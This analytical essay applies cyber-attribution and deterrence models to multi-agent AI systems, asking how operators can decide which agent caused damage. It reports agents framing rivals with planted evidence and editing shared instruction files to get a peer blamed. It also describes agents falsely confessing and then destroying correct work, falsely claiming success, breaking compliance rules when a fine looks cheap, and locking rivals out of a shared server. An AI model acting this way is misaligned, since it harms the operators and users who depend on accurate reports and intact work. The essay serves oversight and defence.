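The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. A false alarm suggests an attack when there was none, a detection failure misses a real attack, and a misidentification identifies the wrong attacker. In 1998, the US initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out.

Whether an improvement in detection strengthens deterrence depends on which error it reduces:

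| Change | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks, all of which point clearly to the culprit | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks while identifying culprits as well as before | Never increases them |
| Missing an attack instead of detecting it without enough evidence to act against the culprit | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprits are especially hard to identify | Can increase them |
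| Refining a signal that was already strong enough to cause retaliation | Can increase them |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the fifth row with an invented example in which Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, but one of its signals can come only from a Saudi attack. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but they produce the same "Saudi" signal. That signal is no longer reliable enough for Iran to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. This makes Iran less sure about apparent Israeli attacks too, and it ends up never retaliating. Israel and Saudi Arabia, which used to attack at 80% and 50% of their opportunities, now attack at every one.

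A new monitor that caught more deletions but often named the wrong agent could do similar harm, because the operator would get more alarms and have less confidence in each one.

The example for the last row has only one attacker. The defender discovers a snippet of code that proves the attacker's guilt but appears in only a quarter of its attacks. When the snippet is missing, the defender now suspects a false alarm and retaliates a third of the time instead of two thirds. The attacker responds by attacking 33% of the time instead of 25%. Similarly, an operator that introduces signed logs could start to dismiss good evidence because it is unsigned.

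A defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In a third example, a defender that makes no commitment retaliates 50% of the time after either its strongest signal or a weaker one, and the attacker always attacks. If the defender commits to retaliating 75% of the time after the strongest signal and never after the weaker one, the attacker attacks only 25% of the time. Retaliating more after every signal would be a mistake, because once most attacks have stopped, a weak signal is more likely to be a false alarm.

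*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that a defender can also sometimes deter an attacker by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. An operator could likewise tell its agents that it keeps records they can't change, though this would deter only agents that care about getting caught.

### When a victim should stay silent

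*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the victim's side as a "blame game". An attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to publicly blame the attacker. Blame would hurt only "vulnerable" attackers, and only "knowledgeable" victims know whether their attacker is vulnerable.

A victim without this knowledge should blame the attacker if the probability $v$ that blame would hurt it is high enough:

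$$v > \frac{m - n}{g + m}$$

Here $g$ is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, $m$ is the loss from blaming one that blame can't hurt, and $n$ is the loss from staying silent. With $g = 4$, $m = 6$ and $n = 1$, the victim needs to be 50% sure that the attacker is vulnerable before blaming it. If public anger raises $n$ to 4, 20% is enough. An operator with an angry customer may likewise accuse an agent on weaker evidence than it would otherwise accept, which makes it easier to frame an agent with planted evidence.

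In this model, an attacker that can't be hurt by blame always attacks, however good the victim's evidence is. Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from improving their own attribution, and do better by reducing what the attacker gains or increasing what it loses when blamed. Sometimes it is rational to tolerate an attack, as Syria did at first when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building.

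Blame can do little harm to a short-lived agent that has finished its task before anyone investigates, or to an agent that the operator has to keep running. In both cases the operator should probably focus on limiting what the agent can delete rather than on proving what it deleted.

The blame game also shows how a third party can start a conflict. If the victim wrongly blames a peaceful rival for the third party's attack, the rival may strike back, and each then has a real grievance. Edwards and colleagues leave out victims who blame a party they know to be innocent, so their model doesn't cover a company that knowingly blames a partner's agent to avoid paying for the damage.

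### Do penalties deter AI agents?

Both models assume that attackers care about punishment. The evidence on whether AI agents do is mixed.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten of the models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash (from 100% to 34%) and Gemma 4 31B (from 100% to 48%). The other five still complied every time.

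This resembles a study of daycare centres in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A small fine can lead people to treat a forbidden act as something they can pay to do. But in the experiment with agents, the company would have paid the fine, so the results show how agents weigh a penalty on their employer, not whether they would avoid one on themselves.

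Punishment by other agents seems to have little effect on AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised humans' contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered those of AI agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents hardly ever retaliated in the next round. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats it as unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

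Arbel and colleagues, however, argue that competent agents respond to penalties that affect their goals if they learn about them while running. The purchasing experiment partly supports this. An assistant told to save money had good reason to ignore a fine that the company would probably never pay, and the models that switched suppliers may have been responding to that incentive.

An agent that keeps no memory between runs can't learn from a past penalty. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) therefore treats sanctions on such agents as containment, which the operator has to enforce with technical limits such as a cap on how often an agent can act. The sanctions also alert the agent's operator that something is wrong. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests making sanctions harsher after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger, starting with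 lower scores, then restricting access, and finally excluding the agent.

The part of Baliga and colleagues' model about suspicion applies whatever the agents want. If B often deletes files, C looks less suspicious when a file disappears. The claim that C will then misbehave more depends on C noticing this and caring about it, but training could produce the same result even if C does neither. If the operator rewards agents for runs in which they aren't blamed for anything, it will reward those that successfully shift the blame, even if no instance ever thinks about punishment.

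### How false accusations damage correct work

C can also use a false accusation to get B to damage its own work. Mao and colleagues, whose tests showed how readily agents accept false blame, also measured what the agents did next across 365 tasks in six areas of work. The agents had some evidence that their work was correct but couldn't check the accusation, so they should have kept the work and asked for more evidence.

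In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate settings for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the settings would disable secure connections, but removed them anyway. Three other models kept the settings and asked the certificate provider to check. When Mao and colleagues replayed 60 secure connections to the site after the settings were removed, all 60 failed.

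| Model | Accepted at least some blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Weaker models mostly confessed and then damaged the work, while stronger models often damaged it after finding evidence in their favour. In about 59% of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, the model had already cited that evidence. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that reasons correctly about an accusation will also act correctly.

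Accusations worked especially well when they were in the project's files, such as the standing instructions that agents read. In 39.7% of those runs, the agent accepted the blame and made the destructive change. In a shared repository, C may be able to edit such a file without sending B a message.

The software around the model also affected how often it damaged work. Grok 4.5 did so in 27.3% of runs with Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, and in 43.1% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

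Mao and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs without any protection:

- A written rule told the agent to demand new evidence that it could check in its workspace before undoing verified work. Damage fell to 13.2% of runs.
- A software gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed. Damage fell to 11.9%.
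- A version of the gate that switched on only when the transcript looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence reduced damage to 10.8%.

These are large improvements, but every accusation in the tests was false, so the results don't show how often the remedies would stop an agent from fixing a real fault. A framer might also satisfy the rule by planting convincing evidence in the workspace.

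### How far to trust an agent's own account

Like the false confessions, false claims of success are a reason to distrust what agents report about their own responsibility. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents frequently reported that they had achieved goals when they hadn't. One said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. If B reports that it restored `rates.csv`, the operator still has to check that the file is there.

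Agents' accounts can also have little to do with their behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B and 764 humans worked in pairs on a game of risk and reward, then divided the credit or blame for each result. Humans who took more account of their partner in the game showed less self-serving bias when dividing credit or blame (a correlation of −0.25). The link was weaker in agents (−0.15) and almost vanished once the researchers allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers caution against relying on such accounts for oversight, though they tested only one fairly old model.

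A false account isn't good evidence that an agent meant to deceive. In the six-agent supply chains of *Audit Without Verification*, agents running a GPT model were right about a fault's origin 6.1% of the time when it started in their own company and 37.2% when it started elsewhere. The difference disappeared among agents at the same distance from the fault, so it isn't good evidence that they were protecting their employers. An agent at the point where the fault enters sees it arrive in the material it receives, so it naturally blames whoever sent it. When all six agents belonged to one company and had no rival to blame, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the fault entered.

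Agents' accounts are still useful as leads. In the private reviews that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested, agents had to support any observation about another agent with evidence from the log. An operator can check that evidence, which isn't possible with a bare confession or denial.

### How sure does an operator need to be?

Suppose the operator thinks agent A is guilty with probability $p$. Acting against A brings a benefit $B$ if A is guilty, mostly by preventing further damage, and does harm $H$ if A is innocent. Acting is worthwhile on average if $pB > (1 - p)H$, which means

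$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

Both models of cyber attacks use the same rule. Baliga and colleagues' defender has a benefit of $y$ and a harm of $1 - y$, which gives a threshold of $1 - y$. The blame game's threshold has the same form if staying silent causes no loss.

The table assumes that stopping a guilty agent is worth 10 whichever step the operator takes:

| Step | Harm if A is innocent | Probability of guilt needed | Justified at 42%? |
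|---|---|---|---|
| Pause A for an hour | 1 | 9% | Yes |
| Withdraw A's right to delete files for a week | 5 | 33% | Yes |
| Remove A permanently | 20 | 67% | No |

If there is a 42% chance that A did it, pausing A is worth 3.6 on average (0.42 × 10 − 0.58 × 1), while removing it is worth −7.4 (0.42 × 10 − 0.58 × 20). The operator can therefore usefully pause A before establishing who did it.

The 42% came from an example with five suspects, in which each of the other four agents was about 14% likely to be guilty. Because 14% is also above the 9% threshold, the operator should pause all five. This would certainly stop the culprit but wrongly pause four agents, for a net value of 6 (10 − 4). The calculation assumes that the harms from each pause add up. If pausing the whole team at once would make it miss a deadline, pausing only A may be better.

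The threshold for removal is probably too low in practice, because a pause already provides much of the benefit. If pausing a guilty A is worth 8 of the 10, removal adds only 2 more, while removing an innocent A does 19 more harm than pausing it. The operator should then be about 90% sure (19/21) that A is guilty before replacing a pause with removal.

The 42% also depends on a guess that another culprit would plant the marker 30% of the time. If the true figure were 10%, A would be 67% likely to be guilty, almost exactly the threshold for removal in the table. The pause would be justified either way, and the operator should prefer a step it can reverse when the decision depends this much on a guess.

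### Do cheap pauses reward framing?

A serious objection to pausing agents on weak evidence is that it makes framing easier. Suppose the operator initially thinks B is 1% likely to be guilty. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 is then enough to pause B, while removing B takes a ratio of about 200. A pause may be all C wants. On Anthropic's shared server, agents were already locking rivals out to keep their own programs running, and an operator that pauses on request would lock rivals out for them.

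The harm also adds up. If C gets B paused 30 times, the total harm is 30, more than the 20 for wrongly removing B. An operator should therefore raise the threshold for an agent that it has already paused and cleared several times.

Baliga and colleagues point out that mild responses can also undermine deterrence. A defender given a weaker weapon is tempted to use it when a stronger one would have deterred the attack. This matters less for AI agents, because a pause works mainly by stopping the agent rather than deterring it.

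The operator could respond by pausing the accuser along with the accused. C would then gain nothing from B's absence, and if C is the culprit, the operator has stopped it. But this would also pause honest agents that report real damage, which could discourage reporting if agents respond to penalties at all. C could also avoid the pause by leaving evidence for the operator to find instead of accusing B. The pause might not deter C if other instances with the same goals are still running.

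Replacing B with a fresh instance keeps B's work going, so C can't use a false accusation to halt it. The operator should freeze B's container rather than delete it, to preserve B's files and memory for the investigation. The replacement also needs its own key, or nobody could later tell its actions from B's. This approach fails if both instances share the cause of the problem. If a false note in the shared memory led B to delete the file, the replacement may read the same note and do the same. The team also loses whatever only B knew, at least for a while, and that loss may be what C wanted.

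Restoring the system from a known good state lets the operator repair the damage without deciding who caused it. It also makes planted evidence less likely to trigger a pause or removal. If the operator can restore `rates.csv` within minutes, another deletion would do less harm, so the benefit of stopping a guilty agent might fall from 10 to 2. The threshold for a pause would then rise from 9% to 33%, and for removal to 91%.

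Restoring a system from a backup also discards honest work done since the backup, and it can overwrite evidence unless the operator copies the damaged system first. The agents must not be able to change the backups. Agent C could also falsely accuse agent B of a fault to get B's correct work rolled back. Some of the false accusations in Mao and colleagues' tests gave agents a reason to roll back correct work.

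For a deleted file, restoring the backup and replacing B is probably the best response, because it gets the billing job running and gives C little reward for the frame. Pausing the accuser makes most sense when no independent record supports the accusation. The operator can also limit how much C gains from planted evidence by announcing in advance that every pause will end after an hour unless a record that no agent can write to supports extending it.

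None of this helps much with irreversible damage, such as leaked customer data. Stopping a guilty agent is then so valuable that the operator should pause suspects on very little evidence, even though many will be innocent.
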